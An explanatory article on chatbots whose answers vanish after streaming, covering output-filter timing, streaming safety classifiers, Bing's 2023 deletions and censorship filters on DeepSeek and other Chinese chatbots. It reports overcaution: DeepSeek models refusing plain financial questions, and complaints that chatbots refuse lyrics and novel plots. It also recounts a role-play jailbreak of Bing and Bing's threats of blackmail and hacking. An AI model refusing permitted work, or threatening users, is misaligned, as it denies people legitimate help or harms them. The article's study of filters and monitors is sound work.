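# Chatbot answers deleted after they appear on screen

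## How a chatbot can show an answer and then delete it

A chatbot retracts an answer when it removes text the user has already begun to read, usually replacing it with a stock refusal or an error message. This happens when a filter separate from the language model flags the model's text only after it has appeared on screen. The best-known example is the chat app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 deleted answers on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had deleted answers two years earlier, on subjects unrelated to China.

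A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and can only add to the end of what it has written. A long answer may take ten seconds or more, so most chat services send the text to the user's screen while the model is still writing, which is called streaming. The user starts reading sooner, and may well do so before any filter has seen enough of the answer to judge it.

### Training, input filters and output filters

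An operator can stop an unwanted answer at three points. An input filter checks the user's question before the model writes anything, so if it blocks the question, there is no answer to delete. Developers also train models to decline certain requests. In a trained refusal, the model writes its refusal as ordinary text, token by token, so nothing on the screen disappears. An output filter checks what the model has written, either during the writing or afterwards.

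Microsoft runs both kinds of filter in its Azure cloud service, passing the user's prompt and the model's reply through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as violence or self-harm. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for adding such filters to a trained model. Training does not catch everything, and without an outside check, anything it misses reaches the user. An operator can also update a separate filter without retraining the model, which matters to a company that rents its model.

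Of the three, only the output filter can retract an answer after it appears. When it does, the model's training has not prevented the answer, and any input filter has let the prompt through.

### Check first or show first

The operator of an output filter can hold text back until the check finishes, which makes the service slower, or show it immediately and risk the user seeing text that the filter then rejects. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the period when the user may see such text an "exposure window". The large American providers offer their customers both options.

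Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for companies that build on OpenAI's models through Azure, describes two ways to filter an answer. By default, the service collects a chunk of text, checks it and releases it before starting on the next chunk. The alternative, called the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and runs the check at the same time. If the filter finds a violation, its signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the faster mode for uses such as creative writing assistants. Zarfati (2023) announced the faster mode in November 2023, in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, for approved customers only, but Microsoft now lists it as available to all customers.

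Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes the same distinction for its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default "synchronous" mode scans every chunk before the user gets it, while the "asynchronous" mode sends chunks immediately and may let inappropriate content through until the scan finishes. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode, because the information may already have reached the user.

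OpenAI's Guardrails software has a stricter default, which shows nothing until every check has finished, according to *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page of its instructions. If a developer turns streaming on, the answer appears immediately, but the page warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger".

None of these settings deletes text from the screen. Stopping the stream, hiding text that has already arrived and replacing it with a stock message are separate actions, though people often confuse them. A stop signal means only that no more tokens will come. In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, the filter blocks later chunks but leaves earlier ones in place. In a sample published by Microsoft, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and the opening words stream normally. Then a message with no text arrives, marking a span of nearly 1,000 characters and giving the reason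 for the stop, a match with protected material. The app still has the words already delivered, and Microsoft tells developers to write their own code to remove them.

When a whole answer vanishes and a polite stock sentence replaces it, the developers designed the app to do that. A dropped connection would leave part of the answer on the screen. The stock sentence may reveal very little, even though Microsoft's signal to the app includes the category of rule the text broke. The app's developers decide whether to show that category to the user.

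### A worked example

Suppose a model on a hypothetical service writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 12 seconds. The output filter checks the text after every 100 tokens, and each check takes half a second. An offending phrase appears at token 420.

If the app shows text immediately, the phrase appears at 8.4 seconds. The filter can't check it until the block is complete at token 500, which takes 10 seconds, and it returns a result at 10.5 seconds. By then the phrase has been visible for 2.1 seconds and the model has written about 100 more tokens, which also disappear if the app clears the whole answer.

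| What the operator does | First words appear | Phrase is visible for |
|---|---|---|
| Shows text at once, checks every 100 tokens | almost immediately | 2.1 seconds |
| Shows text at once, checks the finished answer | almost immediately | 4.1 seconds |
| Holds each block of 100 tokens until checked | after 2.5 seconds | never |
| Holds the whole answer until checked | after 12.5 seconds | never |

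The phrase stays on screen for the time the rest of its block takes to fill, plus the time the check takes. Blocks of 25 tokens would cut this to 0.6 seconds, but the filter would have to run 24 times instead of six, and 25 tokens are often too few to show what a passage is about. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* includes a configuration in which the filter takes blocks of 200 tokens together with 50 tokens of context. *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, an engineering article on tianpan.co, explains the extra 50 as a way to catch a violation that straddles two blocks. With blocks of 200, the phrase in the example would stay up for 4.1 seconds, no better than with a check at the end, because token 420 happens to fall early in the last block.

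Fifty tokens a second is also faster than most people read. Someone reading from the top may not have reached token 420 when the answer disappears, and may not know which part caused the deletion.

### Bing in February 2023

The first famous deletions came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, when people still had to join a waiting list to use it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked it about Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. When Thompson asked how it might retaliate, Bing declined to answer. He then told it to pretend that it was Sydney, its internal code name, and that the rules did not apply. Bing wrote several paragraphs about ways to take revenge on von Hagen, but the text vanished before Thompson could take a screenshot. The message that replaced it began with an apology and continued, "I don't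 know how to discuss this topic".

Thompson tried repeatedly to get the answer back. Bing replied that it could not repeat what it had erased, because the answer had been against its rules. This reply is poor evidence of what erased the answer, because Thompson's request had already said that Bing "just erased" it, and language models readily accept the premise of a question. Later, while recording the screen, Thompson saw another exchange disappear after about 50 lines.

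Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a video of a deletion with the words "Watch as Sydney/Bing threatens me then deletes its message" (Lazar, 2023). My Modern Met gives the date as February 16. TIME reported that the threat included the words "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Kevin Roose of The New York Times described a similar deletion in a passage that Townhall quotes. Bing had just written that, if it could do anything at all, it would want to engineer a deadly virus or persuade an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. Roose wrote that Microsoft's safety filter then "appeared to kick in", and a generic error message replaced the text.

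The word "appeared" is fair, since none of the three could see what was happening on Microsoft's servers. But Lazar's wording, in which the chatbot deletes its own message, describes the technology poorly. A model writes by adding tokens at the end, which gives it no way to remove text already on a screen. A separate output filter running slightly behind the model explains all three accounts, and Microsoft announced this arrangement for its cloud customers nine months later.

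Microsoft publicly addressed the model's behaviour but not the deletions. It said that Bing was prone to going wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it soon limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day. Bing, an American product, was deleting answers about revenge, blackmail and weapons before Chinese companies or political censors made chatbot answers disappear.

### Classifiers that judge unfinished text

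In 2023, an operator who wanted quick verdicts faced a technical problem as well as a choice of settings. Developers had trained most filters on complete texts, and such filters judge partial answers poorly. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete answers and measured its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The classifier scored 92.75 on complete answers but 78.60 when it judged the same answers as the text arrived. The drop came mostly from false alarms, as the classifier flagged about 37% of the harmless answers. In a live app, those answers would disappear for no visible reason.

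Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 29,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for individual words, so that it learned to recognize harmful content partway through an answer. The resulting monitor checks the model's output token by token, counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches a limit set by the operator. At the same size, it scored 97.45. On average, the monitors needed only the first 18% of an answer. As Li and colleagues raised the limit, the share of stops that were justified rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

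The Chinese company Alibaba released a tool of this kind for anyone to download. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that labels each new token safe, controversial or unsafe, and flags an answer only after two suspect tokens in a row, to avoid false alarms. On 813 answers in which people had marked the first bad sentence, the first flag fell inside that sentence about 86% of the time. Reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before the final answer, were harder to classify. With those included, the classifier caught the problem within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. It was about two points less accurate than a sister version that reads the full text.

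Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", defined to cover only the deliberate spread of demonstrable falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. A truthful account of a massacre would not fall under that definition. Accuracy scores averaged over all categories don't show how closely the trained classifier follows it.

Kavumba and colleagues, at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, changed the question that the classifier has to answer. Qwen3Guard looks for the point at which a text has become unsafe. Their StreamGuard estimates where the text is heading. To build the training data they took an unfinished answer, had four language models continue it four times each, and scored each of the 16 continuations for harm from 0 to 1. The average is the risk of the unfinished text:

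risk = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain nothing harmful yet, but most continuations would, so the risk is high. On the 813 Alibaba answers, the largest StreamGuard intervened by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, against 89.9% for the comparable Qwen3Guard. It missed 4.9% altogether, against 7.9% for Qwen3Guard, and raised no more false alarms on harmless answers than Qwen3Guard did. Labels for single tokens are expensive to produce, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming filter that needs none.

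These results come from a rather favourable test. In 91% of the 813 answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so the figures mostly describe answers that are bad from the start. They are less informative about long answers that begin innocuously, such as a history lesson that reaches a forbidden subject in its fifth paragraph. A filter can also count as "on time" by this measure when most of a sentence is already on the screen.

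Still, the check itself now takes almost no time. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. At the 50 tokens a second of the worked example, a new token comes every 20 milliseconds, so the filter can check each token before the next one arrives. An operator with such a filter can hold back a few dozen tokens and rarely have to delete anything. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this with a 40-token buffer. When the filter flagged a passage, the system had the model rewrite it, up to five times. For answers without a reasoning trace, the rewriting added an average wait of about 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at that speed.

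## DeepSeek's disappearing answers in early 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by a hedge fund, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later its free chat app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, and people outside China were asking it about subjects that Chinese platforms suppress. Many of them saw answers appear and then vanish, as Bing's early users had two years before.

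### What users and reporters saw

In the Fortune article *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) described asking R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The model began writing about the 1989 massacre, in which troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters. Then the app deleted the text and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." A question about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, ended the same way after the model had written several paragraphs on human rights violations.

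CNN asked more bluntly what happened in Beijing on June 4, 1989. In *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship*, McCarthy (2025) reports that the answer had mentioned a "military crackdown" when the app erased it. A different stock message replaced it, saying that the chatbot was "not sure how to approach this type of question yet" and offering to talk about math, coding and logic. When McCarthy asked in Chinese, the apology appeared immediately. The app also erased R1's detailed overview of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, which in one test concluded that Beijing's later security law had caused a "significant erosion of civil liberties".

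*DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre*, Tangermann's article for Futurism, describes a less direct case that a Reddit user recorded. The user asked about a well-known photograph in which a man carrying groceries faces tanks. The question named neither the square nor the year, so an input filter looking for those words would have found nothing. The model recognized the image, known as Tank Man, and began to explain it, but the explanation disappeared moments later.

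In two reported cases, DeepSeek's app deleted text that was not critical of China. It seems to have reacted to the subject, or to particular words, with little regard for what the text said about it. In Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?*, a reporter for the US-funded broadcaster asked in English whether Taiwan was part of China, and DeepSeek replied that it had been since ancient times. The same question in Chinese produced a similar answer, close to Beijing's own position, but the app soon deleted it. In NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time*, the chatbot was asked to say hi to a Taiwanese friend. It wrote "Nǐ hǎo" with some friendly emojis, and the app replaced the greeting with the usual apology.

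The most extensive of these press tests was Jinhan Li's (2025) *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Li asked the same questions in English and Chinese.

| Subject | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Taiwan is a sovereign state | 662 words, deleted within seconds | Official position |
| Taiwan's elections, diplomacy, parties and risk of conflict | Four long answers, one deleted (on parties) | Three questions ignored, one answered with slogans |
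| Travel, food, education and geography in Taiwan | Long, factual answers | Answers with political slogans added |
| Tiananmen | Started, then replaced | Started, then replaced |
| Camps in Xinjiang | 677 words, deleted after two seconds | "Vocational education and training centers" |
| The dissident artist Ai Weiwei | About 700 words | No discussion of "specific cases" |
| Xi Jinping's removal of term limits | Refused | Refused |
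| Tibet and the Dalai Lama | About 800 words, deleted within two seconds | Official position |
| "Zero-COVID" policy and protests | Critical answer, deleted after two seconds | Evasion |

Most of the deleted answers were in English, but DeepSeek didn't necessarily filter English more heavily. In Chinese, the model mostly gave the official position or avoided the question, so an output filter had less to remove. The filter also let through some material that a Chinese censor would presumably have stopped. Li reports no deletion of the English answer on Ai Weiwei, which attributed his banning to "persistent criticism of the government".

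The app usually deleted English answers within seconds of the model finishing them, as it would if it showed text immediately and checked the completed answer. But the Tiananmen answers stopped soon after they started, which requires a check on unfinished text. DeepSeek may have run both kinds of check, or a single one that took longer to react to some subjects. Questions about Xi Jinping produced no answer. An input filter could have blocked them or the model could have promptly refused them, which would look much the same on screen.

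Other reporters got different results from similar questions. DeepSeek immediately refused Radio Free Asia's English question about June 4, 1989, in wording unlike either stock message, and answered its Chinese question with a philosophical passage about learning from history. NBC News found that the app might retract an answer one time and respond to the same question immediately another time. One likely reason is that DeepSeek had more than one model in service. McCarthy noted that V3, released a few weeks before R1, gave different answers and appeared to rely more on China's official stance. Not every report specifies which model the reporter used. Language models also vary their wording between attempts, so the same question can produce one answer that triggers a filter and another that doesn't.

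NBC News recorded DeepSeek's app deleting one answer to the question "What is China's 'Great Firewall?'" and keeping another. The deleted answer called the firewall a "comprehensive internet censorship and surveillance system", listed its techniques and mentioned international criticism. The answer that stayed on the screen called it an "essential component of China's internet governance", said most of the population supported it, and mentioned neither censorship nor criticism.

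### Deleted reasoning

R1 is a reasoning model, and DeepSeek's app displayed its reasoning trace as well as the final answer. This made the deletions more revealing. A trace is often long, so users had more time to read before a filter removed the text. It also contains material that a finished answer leaves out, such as facts under consideration and doubts about including them.

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes the usual sequence. The model analyzed the question and considered how to answer it accurately, then the writing stopped and a refusal replaced the entire trace. ChinaFile's explanation is that the model realized partway through that it was about to break the rules, and several reporters used similar language. As with Bing, a separate filter is the simpler explanation. A trace may be deleted right after a sentence about being careful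 with a political subject, but that order doesn't show that the sentence caused the deletion.

If several paragraphs about Tiananmen appear on screen, even for ten seconds, the model must have some information about the subject, whereas a refusal alone would leave that uncertain.

### Screenshots as evidence

Once the app had replaced an answer, the user no longer had a copy, so the only public record of the deleted text was screenshots, screen recordings and passages that reporters had copied down. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to NBC News. It also did not answer when Reporters Without Borders (RSF) later asked about its moderation policies, according to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*.

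A screenshot can show half an answer about Tiananmen, or the stock apology, but it takes two to show that one replaced the other, and anyone can fake them. A recording is better evidence because it shows the order of events and how long the text stayed up. Repeated tests supported the screenshots and recordings, and are enough to establish that the app deleted answers. In the last week of January, reporters at several news organizations tried their own questions and saw the same behaviour, in some cases with the same stock sentence word for word.

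Clips posted online don't show how often the app deleted answers, because people post the striking cases, not answers that stay on screen, such as a 740-word guide to Taiwanese food. Jinhan Li asked five questions about Taiwanese politics in English, and the app deleted two of the answers. Someone who saw only those two would conclude that it deleted everything on the subject. Even two in five isn't a rate, since a reporter chose the questions for their sensitivity and apparently asked each once. Estimating a rate requires a fixed list of questions, many repetitions and a record of every result.

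### The same questions outside the app

DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, so anyone can download the model's numerical parameters and run it without the company's app or servers. This allowed a rough test of where the censorship happened, because censorship that came only from the app should disappear when the model ran elsewhere.

Meyer ran a small version of R1 on a MacBook Pro, and it answered questions about both the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It also provided information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 would not. But it refused to say whether Xi had done any bad things, while it readily answered the same question about Donald Trump. The test is limited evidence about R1 itself, because the full model is too large for a consumer laptop and Meyer used a "distilled" version with eight billion parameters. DeepSeek made the distilled versions by training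 R1's knowledge into small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so their behavior comes partly from those models.

The investor Kevin Xu made a broader comparison in Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models*. Xu asked DeepSeek and Qwen models whether anything politically significant had happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi Jinping was a good president. Xu put each question to the models on a laptop, on the developer's own chat service, and on Nebius, a cloud company with data centers in Finland and France.

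| Where the model ran | DeepSeek on 1989 | DeepSeek on Xi | Qwen on 1989 | Qwen on Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Developer's own chat | Declined | Declined | Answered | Error message |
| Nebius | Refused | Answered in Chinese, in the style of state media | Answered | Answered |

Xu concluded that the censorship happens "in the cloud layer", meaning the service around the model. The Qwen results fit this well, since the only failure was an error message in Alibaba's own chat. The DeepSeek results fit it less well, because on Nebius, away from DeepSeek's servers, the model still refused one question and answered the other like a government news agency. This suggests that its training played a role. The laptop result doesn't rule this out, because the laptop ran DeepSeek-V2, an older model. Xu spent less than an hour on the exercise and called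 it "by no means a systematic assessment".

Other reports were similarly mixed. NBC News found that DeepSeek did not appear to censor in the same way when it ran on a user's own computer. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* cites an X user who ran it locally and got propaganda. The two reports can both be right, since a model can answer a question and still give propaganda. The app deleted the answers, but some of the political slant was in the models and remained when they ran without the app. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) later studied R1's own refusals in *R1dacted*.

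### Why a Chinese company filters

China's main regulation on chatbots is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, signed it along with six other state bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. According to ChinaFile's summary, generated content must "uphold core socialist values" and must not incite the overthrow of the socialist system, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity and social stability.

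Article 17, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), also requires services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A general chatbot with millions of users plainly falls into this category. Developers have to do both before releasing a product to the public, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*.

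Phrases such as "the nation's image" are too vague for an engineer to build from, so a government standards committee set out more detailed requirements in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the current version when R1 came out. It lists 31 risks. Many, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar to any Western company, while others concern China's political system and history. Providers must test what users type in every conversation, "so as to guide the model to generate positive content". They must also monitor the service, deal promptly with problems and retrain the model accordingly. The document has separate sections on keyword libraries, classification models and banks of test questions, including questions that a model should refuse.

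A national standard based on that document took effect on November 1, 2025, too late to explain the January deletions. DeepSeek's Beijing company helped draft it. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's output to be free of all 31 risks. It counts only what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so an output filter can't help a model pass, and the developer has to train the model itself to comply. But a model can pass with up to a tenth of the sample in breach, so a provider that wants to keep such answers from the public also needs a filter.

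Under the same standard, providers are to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". A filter that deletes a greeting to a Taiwanese friend would fall short of that rule.

Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship*, an account of how Chinese companies police their own platforms, explains that the government can hold a company liable for illegal content even if the company did not know it was illegal. Officials give instructions on particular cases but no complete list of banned words, so companies compile their own lists, which differ. A company that is unsure what is banned therefore has good reason to delete too much. For chatbots, Batke and Edelson describe a review mechanism, separate from the model, that checks questions and answers for sensitive words in real time and cuts off the chat when it finds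 them.

None of this fully explains why a user in Germany or the United States would see the deletions. The 2024 document covers services to the public "within the People's Republic of China". The 2025 standard drops those words from its definition, though a technical standard would be an unusual way to extend a law's reach. Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told NBC News that Chinese apps typically censor users in mainland China and try to avoid censoring anyone else. He called DeepSeek's behaviour unusual and expected it to change as public discussion grew. DeepSeek may have had one service for everyone and been unprepared for so many foreign users.

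### Whether this differs from filtering elsewhere

The Chinese Embassy defended the practice as ordinary law enforcement. "Artificial intelligence is not outside the law", its spokesperson Liu Pengyu wrote to NBC News, adding that all governments, including China's, regulate it. Liu did not deny that DeepSeek withheld answers. The statement is true as far as it goes, but it does not address whether the law is defensible, which is what critics dispute. Michael Caster of Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, told Fortune that DeepSeek's controls matched those on Ernie Bot, the earlier chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Caster wanted the response to include international standards based on human rights as well as investment in rival technology.

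Another defence is that Western models are restricted too. In June 2024, the developer Leonard Lin had already argued in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* that all models have biases. He wrote that developers align most chat models for "safety" according to Western moral views, while Chinese models have their own biases, which the government mandates. ChatGPT won't explain how to build a bomb, and ChinaFile found Reddit users complaining that OpenAI's chatbots refused to recite song lyrics or summarize the plots of novels that mention suicide. Aaron Snoswell, who researches AI accountability at the Queensland University of Technology, told CNN that DeepSeek had probably used the same training methods as every other company and written China's official values into the policy.

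Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago calls the comparison a "well-worn false equivalence". Wang told ChinaFile that American restrictions are typically about safety and, at least in principle, open to public debate, whereas China's come from the state and allow no appeal. For Wang, the key difference is the intent behind the restrictions. Intent is hard to establish from outside, and a company may call a rule a safety measure when it mainly fears lawsuits or bad publicity.

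Batke and Edelson call a company's deletions censorship, whatever its motives, if a government has asked for them, formally or informally, and the company faces real consequences for refusing. If the company is applying its own rules, they call it content moderation. DeepSeek's deletions about Tiananmen meet both conditions for censorship, while Bing's deletions about revenge and blackmail met neither, as far as anyone has shown. Some removals outside China also count, since platforms everywhere remove some material because the law requires it. In the United States this is mostly child sexual abuse material, while China's list is far longer and vague enough to cover almost anything. The definition would also apply if the American government pressed companies to change their chatbots' politics. Tangermann noted that in the week before DeepSeek's rise, President Trump had signed an order calling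 for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Whether the definition covers compliance with such a call depends on whether a company would face real consequences for ignoring it.

Someone in Ohio whose answer about Tibet disappears can ask another company's chatbot. In mainland China, the American services are not available, and the domestic ones all operate under the same rules.

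## What network traffic showed about where answers are blocked

Press reports in January 2025 established that DeepSeek's app deleted answers, but not how often or what triggered the deletions. About six weeks later, researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, put a fixed list of questions to DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots. They asked each question five times and recorded the data that passed between each service and the browser. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues report the results in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), which they presented at a network security conference that February.

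### Comparing what the server sent with what the screen showed

The team tested DeepSeek, Baidu-Chat, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao. Three experts on information controls in China helped write 80 questions that these services might treat as sensitive. Each question was written in English, the Simplified Chinese used in mainland China, and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The team sent all 240 versions to each service five times between March 9 and 16, 2025, for a total of 1,200 requests per service.

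A program opened a new chat for every question so earlier questions could not affect the answer. It typed the question one character at a time, as a person would, and saved the text on the page after the service responded. A saved page misses anything that appeared and then vanished, so the researchers also intercepted and decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser. It contained the streamed answer and messages reporting searches and errors. If an answer was in the traffic but not on the page, the service had withheld or removed it.

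One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's server sent two sentences that named Xi Jinping as president and mentioned his position in the Communist Party. They contained no criticism of him or anyone else. The page showed neither sentence, only a message about a problem connecting to the model, followed by "Content security warning: output text data may contain inappropriate content!"

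These tests used DeepSeek's V3 model with web search switched on. Many of the January stories were about R1, and the study has no figures for deletions of R1's reasoning. Ablove and colleagues also counted only blocks imposed from outside the model. They excluded refusals that the models generated themselves, including 36 from DeepSeek.

### Where each service stops an answer

The traffic showed services blocking at three stages: when the question arrived, around the web search, and while the answer was coming back.

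When Qwen blocked a question at the input, it rejected the request with an error that identified the stage. DeepSeek and Kimi opened a connection for the answer but sent only an error through it. Doubao sent a one-line apology in a single piece, and Baidu-Chat suggested a different topic. On DeepSeek's page, an input block left a stock message with no warning beside it. The page looked the same after an answer was retracted or the model refused, so Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to distinguish the three cases.

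If the service decides to search, it does so next. Baidu-Chat stopped 38 times after announcing what it would look up but before sending any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also sometimes stopped after sending the browser a list of links on the forbidden subject but before sending any of the answer. Kimi did this most often, 121 times on 30 questions, which was nearly a third of all its blocks.

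The services differed most at the output:

- DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen broke off the answer and sent an error. The app cleared any text it had displayed and put a message in its place.
- Doubao sent most of an answer normally, then ended it with "Sorry, I can't answer your question". The app presented this sentence as part of the answer, though a pop-up also suggested changing the subject.
- Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer and displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

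DeepSeek's server labelled every answer with the reason it ended. The label was usually "stop", but for a blocked answer it was "content_filter". A refusal written by the model would have been labelled "stop". The label therefore confirms that, for V3, a separate filter removed the answers, which reporters watching the screen could only infer.

Doubao's method is the most misleading of the three, because the model seems to change its mind mid-answer. Baidu-Chat's could be mistaken for a slow connection, but Ablove and colleagues ruled that out because the same questions lost their answers in the same way in repeated runs. A slide from their conference talk shows an example about the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976. Baidu-Chat displayed only the first 28 words of an answer of about 250, in which it said that Mao's campaign had taken China from traditional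 to modern culture and from agriculture to industry. It went on to call Mao the country's "absolute ruler" and say the party had become more authoritarian, but that part was hidden.

Another slide shows all three stages of a request to Qwen about mass surveillance in China. The question passed the input filter. The search returned links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review, and the model wrote about cameras, a police app and arbitrary detentions in Xinjiang. Then the server sent the error "data_inspection_failed", and the warning replaced the answer.

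Alibaba Cloud, which rents Qwen models to other companies, lists the same error in its instructions for developers. According to the Chinese explanation, a service called Green Net has intercepted suspected sensitive content in the input or output. A sample in the company's guide to these filters shows the error in response to a request for a plan to rob a bank. The code therefore shows that a content check stopped the answer, and the accompanying message can show at which stage, but neither shows whether the rule was political or an ordinary safety rule.

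Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes displayed a warning but left the full answer in place. In Qwen's case, the error came from the app's separate request for follow-up questions to suggest to the user.

On DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, blocked answers only "sometimes" appeared on screen before they vanished, according to Ablove and colleagues. Their program could not capture these moments, so their counts of output blocks are upper limits on the number of answers a user would have seen disappear.

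### How often the services blocked

The first four columns of figures show how many questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs. The last column shows the share of each service's blocks that came at the output.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | All (of 240) | Blocks at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 79% |
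| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 62% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11% |

Baidu-Chat and Kimi both blocked more than DeepSeek, the service known for blocking answers. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of its 1,200 runs, Kimi 384 and DeepSeek 230. DeepSeek blocked almost as many questions in English as in Chinese, whereas most of the deletions in Deutsche Welle's test were in English.

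These rates come from questions chosen to provoke a filter, so someone asking for homework help would see far fewer blocks. A service with a low rate isn't necessarily open. Doubao blocked very little, but its model may have avoided sensitive subjects without a filter, and these counts would not show that.

Of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, 143 came at the output, affecting 12% of all its runs. The paper's text gives 143, on 70 questions, as the number of input blocks, but this must be a slip. The paper also gives DeepSeek's output share as 62.2%, and 143 is 62.2% of 230. In addition, DeepSeek's input blocks repeated in all five runs, so 70 questions blocked at the input would have produced 350 blocks. Qwen's input figures fit that pattern, with 165 blocks on 33 questions.

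DeepSeek's and Qwen's cut-off answers were on average nearly as long as their complete ones, while Kimi's usually stopped earlier. Ablove and colleagues conclude that the browser often received almost the entire answer before it was blocked. The averages cover different questions, and a question that triggers a filter may also call for a longer answer. But the finding agrees with what Jinhan Li saw in January, when long English answers disappeared within seconds of being finished. DeepSeek's cut-off answers also varied more in length than its complete ones, so some blocks must have come much earlier than average.

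### Tiananmen at the input, Xi Jinping at the output

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked the plain Chinese question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at the input, in both Simplified and Traditional characters and in every run. No answer appeared, unlike in the popular account of DeepSeek's censorship, where an answer about Tiananmen appears and then vanishes. The four services did the same with "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which asks about a coded way of writing June 4.

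This matches CNN's experience in January, when it asked about June 4 in Chinese and immediately got an apology. The reporters who watched English answers disappear may still be right, because DeepSeek's input filter stopped a largely different set of questions in English. Deutsche Welle, however, saw a Chinese answer about Tiananmen begin and then vanish. The wording of the question, the model or the filter's settings could explain the difference.

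DeepSeek retracted answers to questions that had passed its input filter, including some that look harmless. "Who is the leader of China?" contains no person's name or forbidden event, but a correct answer has to include Xi Jinping. DeepSeek blocked its answer in at least four of the five runs in each language. Baidu-Chat was about as strict with a question on the sources of tension between the United States and China, because the answers mentioned territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The answer to the Reddit user's question about the Tank Man photograph had been blocked in the same way.

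One company's input filter could block a question that another's allowed. Of the 30 questions whose answers were deleted most often at the output, six were blocked at the input on another service. Blocking could also depend on the language. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" at the input in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty at the input in English, but usually answered both in full in Chinese. Its filter may have used different word lists for the two languages, or its developers may have expected the Chinese answers to follow the official position.

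Visible deletions are therefore a poor guide to what an operator most wants to suppress. An operator can refuse a question it recognizes as forbidden before the model starts, so users see an answer vanish only when the operator failed to predict from the question that the answer would be forbidden.

Business users have since run into the same problem with text they supply themselves. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports, with passages attached. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five purely financial questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Eight models from Chinese providers produced only 18 such refusals in 23,736 attempts, but none of the other models in the test refused anything.

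### Why the same question got different results

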